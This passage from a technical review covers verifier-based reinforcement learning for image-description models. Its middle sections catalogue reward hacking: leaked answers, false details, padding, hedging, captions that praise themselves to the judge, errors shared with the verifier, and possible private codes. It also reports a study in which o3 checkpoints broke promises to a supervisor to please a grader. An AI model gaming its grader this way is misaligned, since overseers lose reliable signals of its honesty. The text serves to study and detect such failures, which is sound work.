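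Clarification requests fell by 29% on MathVision and 39% on MathVerse, and clarification became less useful. The reward should have these effects, but the comparison may involve two different base models. Without clarification, the AC-RL model in this test scored 36.71% on MathVision and 36.80% on MathVerse. Those scores match the main results for InternVL3-2B, while the binary-reward scores match those for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If the base models do differ, the reward may not explain the whole change.

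On MathVision, accuracy on questions where the reader made a request was 14.21 points below overall accuracy for AC-RL and 11.43 points below for the binary reward. Gkountouras and Titov treat these gaps as the effect of denying the requests, and also argue from them that AC-RL's remaining requests were more important. However, the gaps show only that the reader made requests on harder questions, not how much the replies helped. If clarification affected only those questions, dividing the accuracy gain by the request rate gives a better estimate. Calculated this way, replies raised accuracy on them by about 3 points for AC-RL and 7 points for the binary reward.

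Training the 3B model took about 50 hours on eight A6000 Ada GPUs, with the 32B reader running on separate hardware. That reader must stay in the system after training, so AC-RL suits teams that already plan to pair a small vision-language model with a strong text-only one.

### One model as Observer and Solver

PRCO uses the same weights for an Observer and a Solver, with a different prompt for each. The Observer receives the image and the question and writes a description. The Solver receives the question and the description, with or without the image, and answers the question.

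For each question, the Observer writes four descriptions and the Solver answers eight times from each, for a total of 32 answers. A description's reward is the share of its eight answers that are right, although it falls to zero if a separate checker finds that the description gives away the answer. The Solver's reward for each answer is

$$r^S = 0.9\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and $r_{\text{format}}$ measures compliance with the required format.

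Each role has its own comparison group. The Observer's descriptions compete with the other descriptions of the same image for the same question:

| Description | Right answers out of 8 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

PRCO compares each of the Solver's answers only with other answers from the same description. To limit the size of the update, it uses the answers from just one description. It picks that description at random from those that led to both right and wrong answers, if there are any. Suppose it picks description 4 and all eight answers have the correct format. The two right answers get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0.1, so their advantages are +0.675 and −0.225.

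Training therefore makes description 4 less likely but makes the two successful solutions based on it more likely. Likewise, description 1 keeps its positive advantage even when an answer based on it is wrong. Vision-SR1 also computes separate advantages, but PRCO applies the advantage based on the reader's success to the description's own tokens.

As with other readers, an accurate description earns little reward if the Solver can't do the mathematics. Miao and colleagues took 200 questions with four descriptions each and compared the rewards with ratings from GPT-5.5, which saw the image. The rewards and ratings agreed on which of two descriptions was better 73.5% of the time, and their rank correlation within questions was 0.51. So even if the ratings are accurate, the reward is informative but noisy.

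### The description the Solver ignores

The Solver needs the image for shapes and layouts that are hard to put into words, but if it has the image from the start of training, it can ignore the description.

Suppose the Solver is right 75% of the time whatever the description contains. All four descriptions then have the same expected reward. With only eight answers each, their measured rewards still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

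$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

Training would reinforce whichever descriptions happened to precede more right answers, even if they were no better than the others.

PRCO avoids this with a warm-up. For the first 40 of its 200 training steps, the Solver receives no image and has to rely on the description. After that, it receives the image too, with an instruction to use the description first and check the image only when necessary. Miao and colleagues found that without the warm-up, the spread of description rewards shrank quickly, which is consistent with the Solver having stopped depending on the descriptions.

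PRCO was trained on ViRL39K and tested on eight benchmarks. The strongest baseline trained under the same conditions was DAPO, a version of GRPO that replaces groups without a training signal, among other changes. DAPO is also the fairest comparison because PRCO uses the same improvements. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 42.45 |
| GRPO | 45.46 |
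| DAPO | 47.41 |
| PRCO | 49.63 |
| PRCO without the warm-up | 47.16 |
| PRCO with no image for the Solver throughout training | 47.74 |
| PRCO with updates from answers only | 48.19 |
| PRCO with a fixed model scoring the descriptions | 48.22 |
| PRCO with updates from descriptions only | 44.52 |

Removing the warm-up lowered the score by 2.47 points, more than removing the description updates did. The effect was smaller for the 3B model, where the average fell from 42.53 to 41.86. Permanently withholding the image also lowered performance, so the best of these schedules withheld it briefly and then restored it.

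Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training the Solver. Updating the model on descriptions as well as answers raised the 7B average by 1.44 points and the 3B average by 0.97. These gains are modest, but PRCO's entire advantage over DAPO was only 2.22 points at 7B, 1.30 at 3B, and 1.26 with Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger base model.

More surprisingly, when a fixed Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged how useful the descriptions were, PRCO did no better than when it skipped description updates. Miao and colleagues suggest that the feedback has to adapt as the Solver's needs change. Training with fixed readers did help in AC-RL and RAPID, but those readers were text-only models, and AC-RL's reader also answered at test time. The PRCO result is therefore evidence against scoring descriptions with a model that won't use them, although RAPID's descriptions worked well with other readers.

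On WeMath, PRCO also made 39.2% fewer perception errors than the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO made 7.6% fewer. PRCO reduced reasoning errors by 23.8%. GPT-5.1 classified the errors using the image, the model's response and the correct answer, and was told to label a failure as perceptual if a misreading caused the later mistakes. The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the description reward, because PRCO also used DAPO's improvements and wrote an explicit description before answering.

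The extra turns increase the computation needed for training. PRCO generates 36 outputs per question before any resampling. With four answers per description instead of eight, it generated 20 outputs and still beat DAPO with 12 rollouts.

### Different advantages within one output

MoCA avoids separate turns. Its policy model marks the description blocks, and a text-only reader, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, tries to answer from them. The training program can then change the advantage for the tokens in those blocks alone.

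The reward starts as a sum, with $R_O$ for the answer and $R_P$ for the reader's verdict:

$$R = R_O + 0.3\,R_P$$

If the answer is right, every token receives the usual advantage $A$. If it is wrong, Wang and colleagues adjust the advantage for the description tokens:

$$A_{\text{description}} = \begin{cases} A + 0.2\,|A| & \text{if the reader succeeds} \\ A - 0.2\,|A| & \text{if the reader fails} \end{cases}$$

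In the first case, the description was sufficient, so the fault probably lies in the reasoning. In the second, the description is the likelier cause. Here is the rule applied to a group of four:

| Reader's verdict | Answer | Reward | Advantage for reasoning | Advantage for description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | right | 1.3 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| rejected | right | 1.0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| accepted | wrong | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
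| rejected | wrong | 0 | −0.65 | −0.78 |

The third rollout shows that the protection is only partial. Its description led the reader to the right answer, but training still makes that description less likely, at 80% of the usual strength. A coefficient of 1 instead of 0.2 would remove the penalty. Wang and colleagues chose their settings by testing several on 3B models.

The rule doesn't change the second rollout, where the answer is right although the reader rejected the description, so both parts still receive the same positive advantage. MoCA therefore corrects some of the blame after wrong answers, but unlike a hard gate, it can't stop a lucky answer from reinforcing an insufficient description.

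A different problem arises when every answer in the group is wrong. If one description passes and three fail, the rewards are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. The rollout with the passing description has an advantage of +0.225 for its reasoning and +0.27 for its description, so training reinforces the faulty reasoning too. Separate turns, as in PRCO, avoid this because a good description adds nothing to the Solver's reward.

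Wang and colleagues tested the credit rule by removing it and then removing the description check. V* requires models to find small details in high-resolution images. The other columns average three benchmarks each.

| Version | V* | Perception, including V* | Documents | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MoCA | 86.6 | 82.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| Plain sum, no credit rule | 83.1 | 80.0 | 43.7 | 53.1 |
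| Answer reward only | 79.7 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 53.5 |

On V*, the description reward added 3.4 points and the credit rule added another 3.5. Across all nine benchmarks, the credit rule raised the average by 1.6 points, from 58.9 to 60.5, slightly more than the 1.2 points added by the description reward. Reasoning scores barely moved, which suggests that the credit rule mainly improved perception. The gain is surprisingly large for a 20% change that applies only after wrong answers, so it would be worth repeating the runs before others rely on its size.

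Before training, prompting the model to use the marked blocks lowered its V* score from 71.4 to 68.3, so the format itself did not produce these gains.

The formula doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that the protection also makes training robust when the reader wrongly rejects a sufficient description. In their human study, this was the more common of the reader's two errors. After a wrong answer, a wrongly rejected description loses its protection and receives the larger penalty. The small coefficient limits both this damage and the benefit of a correct verdict.

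### Verifiers that intervene during reasoning

AC-RL's reader comments only once, after the description is complete. In *Guided Verifier*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (February 2026) tested a verifier that comments after every reasoning step. They trained this 8B model on 2,792 dialogues in which a guide corrects a solver, then froze it. The verifier sees the image, points out errors and suggests what to do next, for up to ten turns.

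The reward gives 0.8 for a right answer, 0.1 for format and up to 0.1 for avoiding steps that the verifier marks as hallucinated. If the verifier marks one step in four, the policy model loses only 0.025, compared with the 0.3 it would lose for a clarification in AC-RL. This penalty for relying on the verifier is so small that an output with one marked step in four earns more reward on average if the verifier's help raises the chance of a right answer by just over 3 percentage points.

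On MathVerse, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46.83, and ordinary GRPO raised this to 47.77. Training with an unspecialized verifier gave 49.62, and training with a specialized one gave 51.07. The models trained with a verifier also used it at test time, while the GRPO model had none, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy model itself learned. Adding an unspecialized verifier to the untrained policy model lowered its score to 45.69, while adding the specialized one raised it slightly, to 47.23.

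A mistaken verifier can also add to the policy model's errors. In one example from Sun and colleagues, four buckets hold 20 baseballs in total. The policy model counted six in each bucket, the verifier marked the count correct with an instruction to multiply by four, and the system answered 24. In another, the verifier rejected a valid solution because the solution did not use the expected method, which wasted a turn. Verifier comments during reasoning can therefore affect the answer directly, whereas a wrong verdict after the output affects only the training update.

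### Learning when to try again

*When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu et al., October 2026) presents MOTIVE, which trains a model to decide whether to keep its own answer. MOTIVE checks answers instead of descriptions, but it also has to assign credit across turns. The model estimates the probability that each answer is right under five different prompts and averages the estimates. If the average is at least 0.5, it returns the answer. Otherwise it tries again, generating at most three answers in total.

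The reward subtracts a cost $c$ for each of the $n$ extra attempts:

$$r = \text{correctness of the final answer} - c\,n$$

This reward updates only the answer tokens. A separate loss trains the model's verdicts to match whether each answer was right, so a correct final answer can't reinforce an earlier wrong verdict.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 60.49% without checking, 63.62% with an untrained self-check and 68.63% with MOTIVE. MOTIVE also chose correctly between keeping and revising an answer 79.69% of the time, against 72.32% for the untrained self-check, and used slightly fewer turns (2.23 against 2.46).

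It is unclear how much the separate loss contributed. Zhu and colleagues list a version trained only with GRPO, but its scores are identical to the untrained model's on all five benchmarks for all three base models, which is implausible for a separately trained model.

They also had an untrained 3B model write and answer its own check questions before giving a verdict. On TableVQA, a test of reading tables, accuracy was 53.66% with one such question and 51.44% with three. All five fixed prompts did better, at 55% to 57%. A misreading can carry over into the check, as with self-judging in PeRL-VL.

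## How a model can earn the reward with a bad description

Training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, so the policy model can learn to exploit any weakness in the verifier, which is a form of reward hacking. Published training runs contain several examples, and other kinds are possible in principle.

| How the description earns its reward | Evidence so far | Sign in logs or samples |
|---|---|---|
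| It gives the answer or a worked solution | observed in training | fewer outputs contain a description |
| It has false details that don't change the answer | observed in samples | none in the logs; errors appear when someone compares samples with images |
| It disguises the answer as a visible detail | possible in principle | the description "reads" a label that the image lacks |
| It is padded, hedged or almost empty | observed in training | length rises or falls steadily |
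| It praises itself to the judge | observed in samples | remarks about the description's own quality |
| It has errors that the verifier also makes | indirect evidence | the pass rate rises but accuracy does not |
| It uses a private code that the reader understands | possible in principle | other readers do much worse with it |

### Writing the answer instead of a description

Answer leakage works with a text-only reader because the reader can copy a solution that the policy model wrote instead of a description.

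RAPID's prompt tells the policy model twice not to answer the question, but the model learned to do so anyway. Gou and colleagues tracked the share of outputs that contained a valid description. Without a penalty for leakage, that share fell rapidly. With the penalty, it stayed above 95% for the first 150 steps, the point at which they took their final 7B model. The reward with the penalty is

$$R = \hat{R} - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{R} = 1 \text{ and the output has no description}]$$

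where $\hat{R}$ is 1 if the reader answers correctly and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

A bare solution that gives the reader the right answer still earns 0.9. Solving therefore earns more reward on average than describing if it succeeds more than 1.11 times as often, for example 60% of the time instead of 50%. However, RAPID strengthens the penalty by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table compares two groups of four outputs. One has a successful description, a successful solution and two failures, while the other has three successful descriptions and a successful solution.

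| Output | Reward | Advantage, two failures | Advantage, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, reader right | 1 | +1.10 | +0.58 |
| Solution only, reader right | 0.9 | +0.89 | −1.73 |
| Reader wrong | 0 | −1.00 | |

When every output succeeds, the outputs differ only in their penalty, and the division turns that difference into a strong signal. On harder questions, training reinforces the solution almost as much as the description.

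The penalty raised the 7B system's average from 52.1 to 53.2 and the 3B system's from 47.4 to 47.9. At 7B, training on descriptions without the penalty had already produced most of the total gain, so leakage only weakened the training signal.

RAPID's check accepts an output that contains both a description and a solution. Gou and colleagues chose this rule because an honest description sometimes has to include the answer, as when the question asks what time a clock shows. They also tried a stricter check that penalized any part of a solution, and report an average of 51.1, lower than with no check. But the strict version's scores on all seven benchmarks are identical to those they list for a model trained with a different reader, so one set is probably a copying error, and the reported average is a weaker reason to avoid the strict rule than the clock example.

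In a manual audit of 400 outputs from the trained model, 19 had no valid description. The check caught 14 of these and missed five. It also wrongly rejected two of the 381 valid descriptions. Gou and colleagues consider the misses too rare to affect accuracy, which is plausible for a run of this length. However, in all five misses the model announced a description, worked through the mathematics, and ended by saying that the description agreed with the calculation. This pattern earns the full reward, so a longer run could make it more common.

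PRCO checks for leakage with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which receives the question and the description but not the image. A description that leaks earns no reward, which is a much harsher penalty than RAPID's.

When Miao and colleagues removed the checker, the 7B model's average score fell from 49.63 to 48.68. Most of this drop came from WeMath, where the score fell by 6.1 points, while scores on MathVerse and LogicVista rose slightly. Miao and colleagues don't report how often the checker was wrong or how many descriptions leaked the answer without it, so the evidence that the checker works by preventing leakage is indirect.

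Under this rule, a wrong "leak" label can give the best description in a group the lowest advantage. In the earlier group of four descriptions with rewards of 0.75, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.25, the best one has an advantage of +0.25. If the checker wrongly flags it, its advantage falls to −0.31, the lowest of the four. The checker is most likely to make this mistake on questions like the one about the clock, because the visible fact is also the answer.

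MoCA has no separate leakage check and relies on an instruction to use the perception blocks only for details from the image. In one published sample, the model is asked which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides. The perception block says that three are present and AWS is missing, then declares AWS the correct answer. A text-only reader could copy that answer without learning anything else about the slides. The ordinary GRPO model listed many of the logos it found but answered incorrectly, so its more informative description would have earned less than MoCA's. The sample shows that leakage survived training in MoCA, but not how common it was.

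The most reliable defense is to hide the question from the policy model, as CapRL does, since a model can't answer a question it hasn't seen. But the model can then write only a general description, which worked less well than a question-specific one in RAPID. If the model must see the question, a leakage check can still miss partial solutions, such as a description that contains most of the calculation and stops one step before the answer.

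### False details that leave the answer right

Text-only readers miss false details that don't make the answer wrong. A published RAPID sample shows how inaccurate a description can be and still lead to the correct choice on a multiple-choice question. The image is a chart of fuel consumption for five cars, including the Xtam. The question is how many gallons an Xtam driver uses in a year by driving 4,250 miles a month on motorways. The options include 1,250 and 1,500 gallons.

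The trained model's description gives the Xtam's motorway figure as 33 miles per gallon. The true figure is almost certainly 34, because 51,000 miles a year divided by 34 is exactly 1,500 gallons. With 33, the reader gets about 1,545 gallons and still chooses 1,500, as it would with any figure from 30 to 37. The description also ends with the false statement that the image has no information relevant to the question.

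Gou and colleagues present this sample as an improvement. It is one in the sense that the untrained model's description gave no fuel figures, so the reader could not have calculated anything. A slightly wrong number earned a higher reward than a missing one.

This kind of error doesn't show up in training logs, because the reward is as high as for a correct reading. To find it, someone has to compare a sample of rewarded descriptions with their images. Requiring an exact numerical answer would have caught the misread figure, since 1,545 is not 1,500, but it would not catch errors in details that the calculation doesn't use, such as another car's top speed.

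A description could also give away the answer through a false detail. Another RAPID sample has a geometry diagram with one angle marked 50° and asks for a second angle, which is 65°. A policy model could solve the problem and write that the second angle "is labeled 65°." A leakage checker without the image would take this for an ordinary visual detail, and the reader would answer correctly. Only a comparison with the diagram would reveal that the label does not exist. The model in this sample didn't do this. Its description gave the 50° angle and the relations needed to find the other one.

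Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not directly verify every visual statement. A second check that uses the image, as in CCCaption and PeRL-VL, can cover some of the statements the reward misses, but the model may learn to exploit that check too.

### Padding, omission and hedging

CapRL's experiment with judges that see the image shows that a model can quickly start optimizing for caption length. Xing and colleagues had two judges rate captions from 1 to 5 using the same criteria of completeness, detail and accuracy, but the captions got longer with one judge and shorter with the other.

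With UnifiedReward as the judge, captions got shorter until the model produced only the text ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many short captions from image-generation datasets. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, captions grew long and filled with material unrelated to the image.

A sample from the second model describes a chart of how many Republicans said Donald Trump fights for their beliefs. The description has ten numbered sections, several of which speculate about what the results might imply. It says younger groups had lower percentages than older ones, but gives 76% and 82% for the younger groups and 51% and 68% for the older ones. The chart shows 92% for people aged 50 to 64. The commentary doesn't correct the description's figures and makes them harder to find.

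A plot of average caption length would have revealed both problems early, unlike the training reward, which rose as the captions came to fit each judge's preference. An independent test also helps, though a small gain on it can hide the problem. For example, the padded captions still scored higher on Prism than the untrained model's captions.

Designers mostly respond by limiting length. MoCA, like CapRL++, penalizes text above a set limit, for example 800 tokens of perception text. An upper limit doesn't stop captions from getting shorter, so BalCapRL also needed a minimum length. A model can also fill the permitted length with text of little value.

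When Qwen3-8B was the reader during training, the descriptions averaged only 153 tokens, compared with 654 when the reader was R1-Distilled-7B. To lengthen the shorter descriptions, Gou and colleagues added a penalty of 0.0003 for each token of difference from a target of 650, and the average rose to 627. They report only a minor improvement in accuracy and conclude that the extra text was often uninformative. The conclusion is plausible, but their table lists identical scores with and without the penalty, so the experiment can't support it.

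Even with a text-only reader, the model has an incentive to pad its description, because extra text may help the reader and rarely hurts. One CapRL caption, published as an example of good image understanding, describes a couple on a bench in front of a British flag. Three of its 11 numbered sections cover the flag, and it uses "likely" or "possibly" 11 times, including for the species of a plant.

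Such hedging helps a model that is unsure, because a judge can't easily mark "possibly a sailor's cap" as false, but a text-only reader can still use it to choose an option. Multiple-choice questions already reward guessing, and CapRL's published prompt may strengthen that incentive because its examples include an extra option for questions the caption can't answer. If the reader picks that option whenever a detail is missing, the model does better by making a guess that has some chance of being right than by leaving the detail out. Scoring "possibly a sailor's cap" the same as "a sailor's cap" would remove the advantage of hedging, but it would also penalize honest uncertainty.

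Hedging still commits the model to something. General remarks about mood or composition don't, which is why BalCapRL accepts only pointable claims.

### Persuading the judge

A judge reads the description as well as checking it, so the text can influence the verdict without describing the image better. The clearest example is the caption of the Republican survey chart, which has two paragraphs of self-praise after its ten sections. They call the description accurate, comprehensive and "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image." The caption also says that a text-only model could use it to answer many questions. Xing and colleagues found that models trained with this judge repeatedly asserted the quality of their captions, and interpreted this as reward hacking.

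The other judge favored brevity, but its captioner also praised its own work. Its much shorter caption of the same chart ends by saying that the description captures the study's findings in detail. The experiment did not test praise separately from length, so it doesn't show how much the praise itself raised the scores. A simple, direct test would be to add the same self-praise to a fixed set of captions and measure how much the judge's scores change.

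In the MoCA experiments, Wang and colleagues trained one version with a language model that judged final answers from a plain instruction, and another with a judge that had to follow a fixed procedure. Neither version had a reward for descriptions, so the evidence concerns only answers. The average score over nine benchmarks was 55.9 with the plain judge and 57.7 with the procedure. Wang and colleagues report that the model exploited the plain judge and that training became less stable, but they don't describe the exploit or show an example. Part of the difference in scores may be that the plain judge made more mistakes.

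The fixed procedure makes the judge identify the type of answer, extract the marked final answer and compare it with the correct one. If the answer is a number or a short phrase, confident language elsewhere in the output should not affect the score. If it is a sentence or longer, the judge still has to decide how close its meaning is to that of the correct answer, so persuasive language is more likely to affect the score.

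This defense is harder to apply to descriptions, because a description has no single marked answer to extract. The nearest equivalent is to split the description into separate claims. "This account is thorough and accurate" would then be a separate claim, and BalCapRL's judge should reject it because thoroughness is not visible in a photograph. But confident wording can remain inside a claim about a visible fact. A judge that is unsure of a gauge's reading might accept "The gauge clearly reads 68" because of the word "clearly." Whether this happens often enough to affect training is an open question.

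### Errors that the policy model and verifier share

A verifier is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the policy model. Suppose each misreads 20% of the bars in a set of charts, and the verifier accepts the policy's reading when it matches the verifier's own. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over four wrong values, both give the right value 64% of the time and the same wrong value 1% of the time, so about 1.5% of the accepted readings are wrong.

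Now suppose the verifier still misreads 20% of the bars overall, but repeats half of the policy model's mistakes exactly. Both models then give the same wrong reading for 10% of the bars and the right reading for 70%, so 12.5% of the accepted readings are wrong. That share is about eight times as large as before, even though the verifier is just as accurate. The verifier also accepts 80% of readings instead of 65%, so the training log looks better.

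Of all possible verifiers, the policy model itself is the most likely to share the policy's errors. PeRL-VL's results were weaker when the policy judged its own descriptions than when GPT-4o judged them, which fits this explanation. But GPT-4o is also a better judge in general, so the difference could come from shared errors or from the policy's weaker judging ability. The same applies to CapRL's comparison, where the judge that rewarded padding was the model the captioner started from.

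Leakage checks can have this weakness too. RAPID uses the policy model to decide whether its own output contains a description. Training updates the model only on its descriptions, so it never rewards lenient checks, but the checker's weights still change at every step. PRCO's checker stays fixed, but in the run that trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, it was the same model that the policy started from. The checker doesn't have to read the image, so shared visual errors don't matter, but both models may apply the same standard for what counts as giving away an answer.

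Training with known correct answers limits the reward for misreading an image. In PRCO, a misreading that both roles share earns a reward only if the answer is still correct. A judge that sees the image but has no reference facts does not provide this check.

When the same weights both write the description and answer from it, training could also produce phrases that help the reader choose the right answer but don't describe the image in a way anyone else would understand. The PRCO and Vision-SR1 papers don't report such a code. RAPID's descriptions worked with readers that took no part in training, which is good evidence against a code in that system. Other teams can run the same test by giving a sample of descriptions to an unrelated model.

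Using a verifier from a different developer reduces the risk of shared errors but may not eliminate it. Some details, such as a small label or a partly hidden object, are hard to make out in the image itself, and many models are likely to misread them in the same way.

### Learning to please the grader

All of these failures come from rewarding a verdict in place of the quality the designer wants. More capable language models can also form beliefs about what a grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues developed a way to measure this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

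A model that follows its developer's wishes behaves identically to one that follows the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell these apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced the same task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The difference in how often they broke it measures how strongly the model follows the grader.

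Documents work better than instructions for this purpose because a model may recognize that a preference stated in its prompt is a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected the real graders to reward that choice.

The researchers applied the method to different stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had no safety training:

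| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also tested harmless coding preferences, such as which quotation mark to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. Behavior changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

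These results don't mean that the small captioning models knew they had a judge, because if longer captions earn higher rewards, GRPO makes them more likely even in a model with no concept of a judge. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, so padding alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking. The o3 tests also involved coding and honesty, not image descriptions, and the stages tested had not gone through the safety training that a released model receives.

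The results matter more for stronger models. When the verifier is right, a model that describes images honestly and one that writes whatever the verifier will accept can produce the same text and earn the same reward. Training on more images can't distinguish the two unless the verifier makes mistakes on some of those images. The difference may appear only after training, when nobody checks the descriptions or a different verifier does. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a capable model will describe images honestly when its descriptions aren't checked.

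A version of the same experiment could test for this directly. One copy of a policy model would learn from documents that its verifier rewards complete descriptions even if they contain guesses, and another copy would learn that the verifier accepts only details that are certain. Both would then describe the same images with no verifier present. If the first copy guessed much more often, its honesty would depend on what it believed the verifier rewarded. CapRL's two judges also produced opposite behavior from one starting model, but their rewards differed. Here only the model's beliefs would differ, so the test would show whether the model had learned to fit its descriptions to what it believed the verifier rewarded or had only picked up habits that earned rewards in training.

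## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

Most of these exploits work because the verifier accepts descriptions it should reject. To find out how often that happens, a team has to label a sample of descriptions independently and compare the labels with the verifier's verdicts.

### MoCA's human study

Wang and colleagues drew 979 descriptions at random from their model's rollouts. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read each description with its question and the correct answer, but without the image. They judged whether the description contained all the facts needed to deduce the answer, and their majority vote became the label. The verifier was the text-only reader from training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

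| | Annotators: sufficient | Annotators: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 550 | 44 (false accepts) |
| Verifier rejects | 90 (false rejects) | 295 |
| Total | 640 | 339 |

The verifier agreed with the annotators on 86.3% of the descriptions. That figure combines two kinds of error with different effects on training, so it helps to separate them. Let $t$ be the accept rate for good descriptions and $f$ the accept rate for bad ones:

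$$t = \frac{550}{640} = 85.9\% \qquad f = \frac{44}{339} = 13.0\%$$

A third figure is the share of accepted descriptions that are good, which is 550 out of 594, or 92.6%.

The verifier rejected 14.1% of the good descriptions and accepted 13.0% of the bad ones, so it was about equally prone to both errors. Wang and colleagues call it conservative because false rejects made up 9.2% of the sample and false accepts only 4.5%, but that gap is mostly due to the sample containing almost twice as many good descriptions as bad ones.

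### When good descriptions are rarer

The 92.6% depends on the base rate, the share of all descriptions that are good, which was 65.4% in this sample. If that share is $g$, the share of accepted descriptions that are good is

$$\frac{g\,t}{g\,t + (1-g)\,f}$$

The table applies the formula with MoCA's two accept rates held fixed.

| Good descriptions | Accepted by the verifier | Good among the accepted |
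|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 98% |
| 65% (the study) | 61% | 93% |
| 50% | 49% | 87% |
| 20% | 28% | 62% |
| 5% | 17% | 26% |

If only 20% of descriptions are good, as might happen early in training or on hard questions, more than a third of the accepted ones are bad. If only 5% are good, about three quarters of the accepted ones are bad. A team that plans to reuse accepted descriptions as training data should therefore measure the share of all descriptions that are good, too.

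The direction of training is less sensitive to it. In a large group of rollouts, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{good}} = (1-g)(t-f) \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = -g\,(t-f)$$

When $g$ is 20%, a good description has an expected advantage of +0.58 and a bad one has −0.15. Both signs are correct as long as $t$ is larger than $f$.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this condition for reinforcement learning with noisy verifiers in general. The difference $t-f$ is called Youden's index. If it is positive, training eliminates incorrect outputs, and verifier errors mainly affect how long that takes. If it is zero, the reward favors neither correct nor incorrect outputs, and if it is negative, incorrect outputs come to dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial verifier errors reproduced the boundary at zero. MoCA's index is 0.73,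 well above zero, so its average training signal is about 73% as strong as a perfect verifier's.

### What each error teaches the model

Suppose a group contains two good descriptions and two bad ones. The table shows each description's advantage when all four verdicts are right, when the verifier accepts the first bad description, and when it rejects the second good one.

| Description | All verdicts right | One false accept | One false reject |
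|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Good 2 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bad 1 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bad 2 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Because of the false accept, training reinforces a bad description as strongly as the good ones, and the good ones receive half the reinforcement they otherwise would. Because of the false reject, training discourages a good description as strongly as the bad ones.

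As with errors in reference facts, systematic verifier mistakes do more harm than random ones. If a text-only reader regularly fails at trigonometry, it rejects complete descriptions of triangles, and the policy model gets more reward by working out the angle itself. Repeated false rejects can therefore encourage answer leakage. If the verifier repeatedly accepts the same kind of error, the model learns to make that error.

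For the same reason, error rates measured on ordinary outputs can rise during training. MoCA's 13.0% false accept rate is an average over all kinds of bad descriptions. Suppose that 95% of them contain ordinary mistakes, which the verifier accepts 9% of the time, and the other 5% hedge by listing several possible values for a detail, which it accepts 90% of the time. The average is then 13%, but the verifier accepts hedged descriptions more often than good ones, so training favors them even though the overall index is positive. If they grow to half of all bad descriptions, the false accept rate rises to almost 50%, although the verifier has not changed.

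### What the annotators could not judge

MoCA's annotators never saw the images, so the study measures whether descriptions were sufficient, not whether they were true. The annotators would have labeled the description that misread the revenue chart, giving 68 instead of 60, as sufficient for the question about the highest quarter, and the verifier's approval would have counted as correct. If a tenth of the 550 approvals counted as correct were for descriptions with a false detail, only 83% of the accepted descriptions would be both sufficient and true.

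The annotators also knew the correct answer. Text can seem to support a conclusion more clearly to someone who already knows it, so they may have labeled some incomplete descriptions as sufficient, which would inflate the count of false rejects. They could also have accepted a description that only states the answer, since the instructions did not mention leakage.

### The language shortcut rate

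A related measurement looks for right answers that the description does not support. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, define the language shortcut rate as

$$\text{LSR} = \frac{\text{right answers with an insufficient description}}{\text{all samples}}$$

Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was not used in training, receives the question and the description without the image. If it can't answer correctly, the description counts as insufficient.

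This test benefits from an outside judge, because Vision-SR1's policy model judges itself during training. However, the rate doesn't include cases where Gemini can take the same shortcut, as in the stop sign question. Giving the judge only the question would identify these cases.

The rate also counts the judge's own reasoning failures as shortcuts. Li and colleagues found the highest rates in visual mathematics and ask whether training on such problems only teaches models to guess without looking. But the rates may be high partly because Gemini, the judge, failed to solve hard problems even when the descriptions were adequate.

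The rate is a share of all answers, including wrong ones, so it can be low even when the problem is common among right answers. On MATH-Vision, a set of competition problems, the 7B model trained with the self-reward had a rate of 13.2% and an accuracy of 46.7%. If both figures cover the same questions, about 28% of its right answers came with an insufficient description.

Li and colleagues report that the self-reward lowers the average rate, but their published averages don't all match the eight benchmark scores beside them:

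| Model | Published average, with and without self-reward | Recalculated average, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 5.6 and 7.6 | 5.8 and 5.7 |
| 7B | 6.7 and 7.9 | 6.8 and 7.8 |

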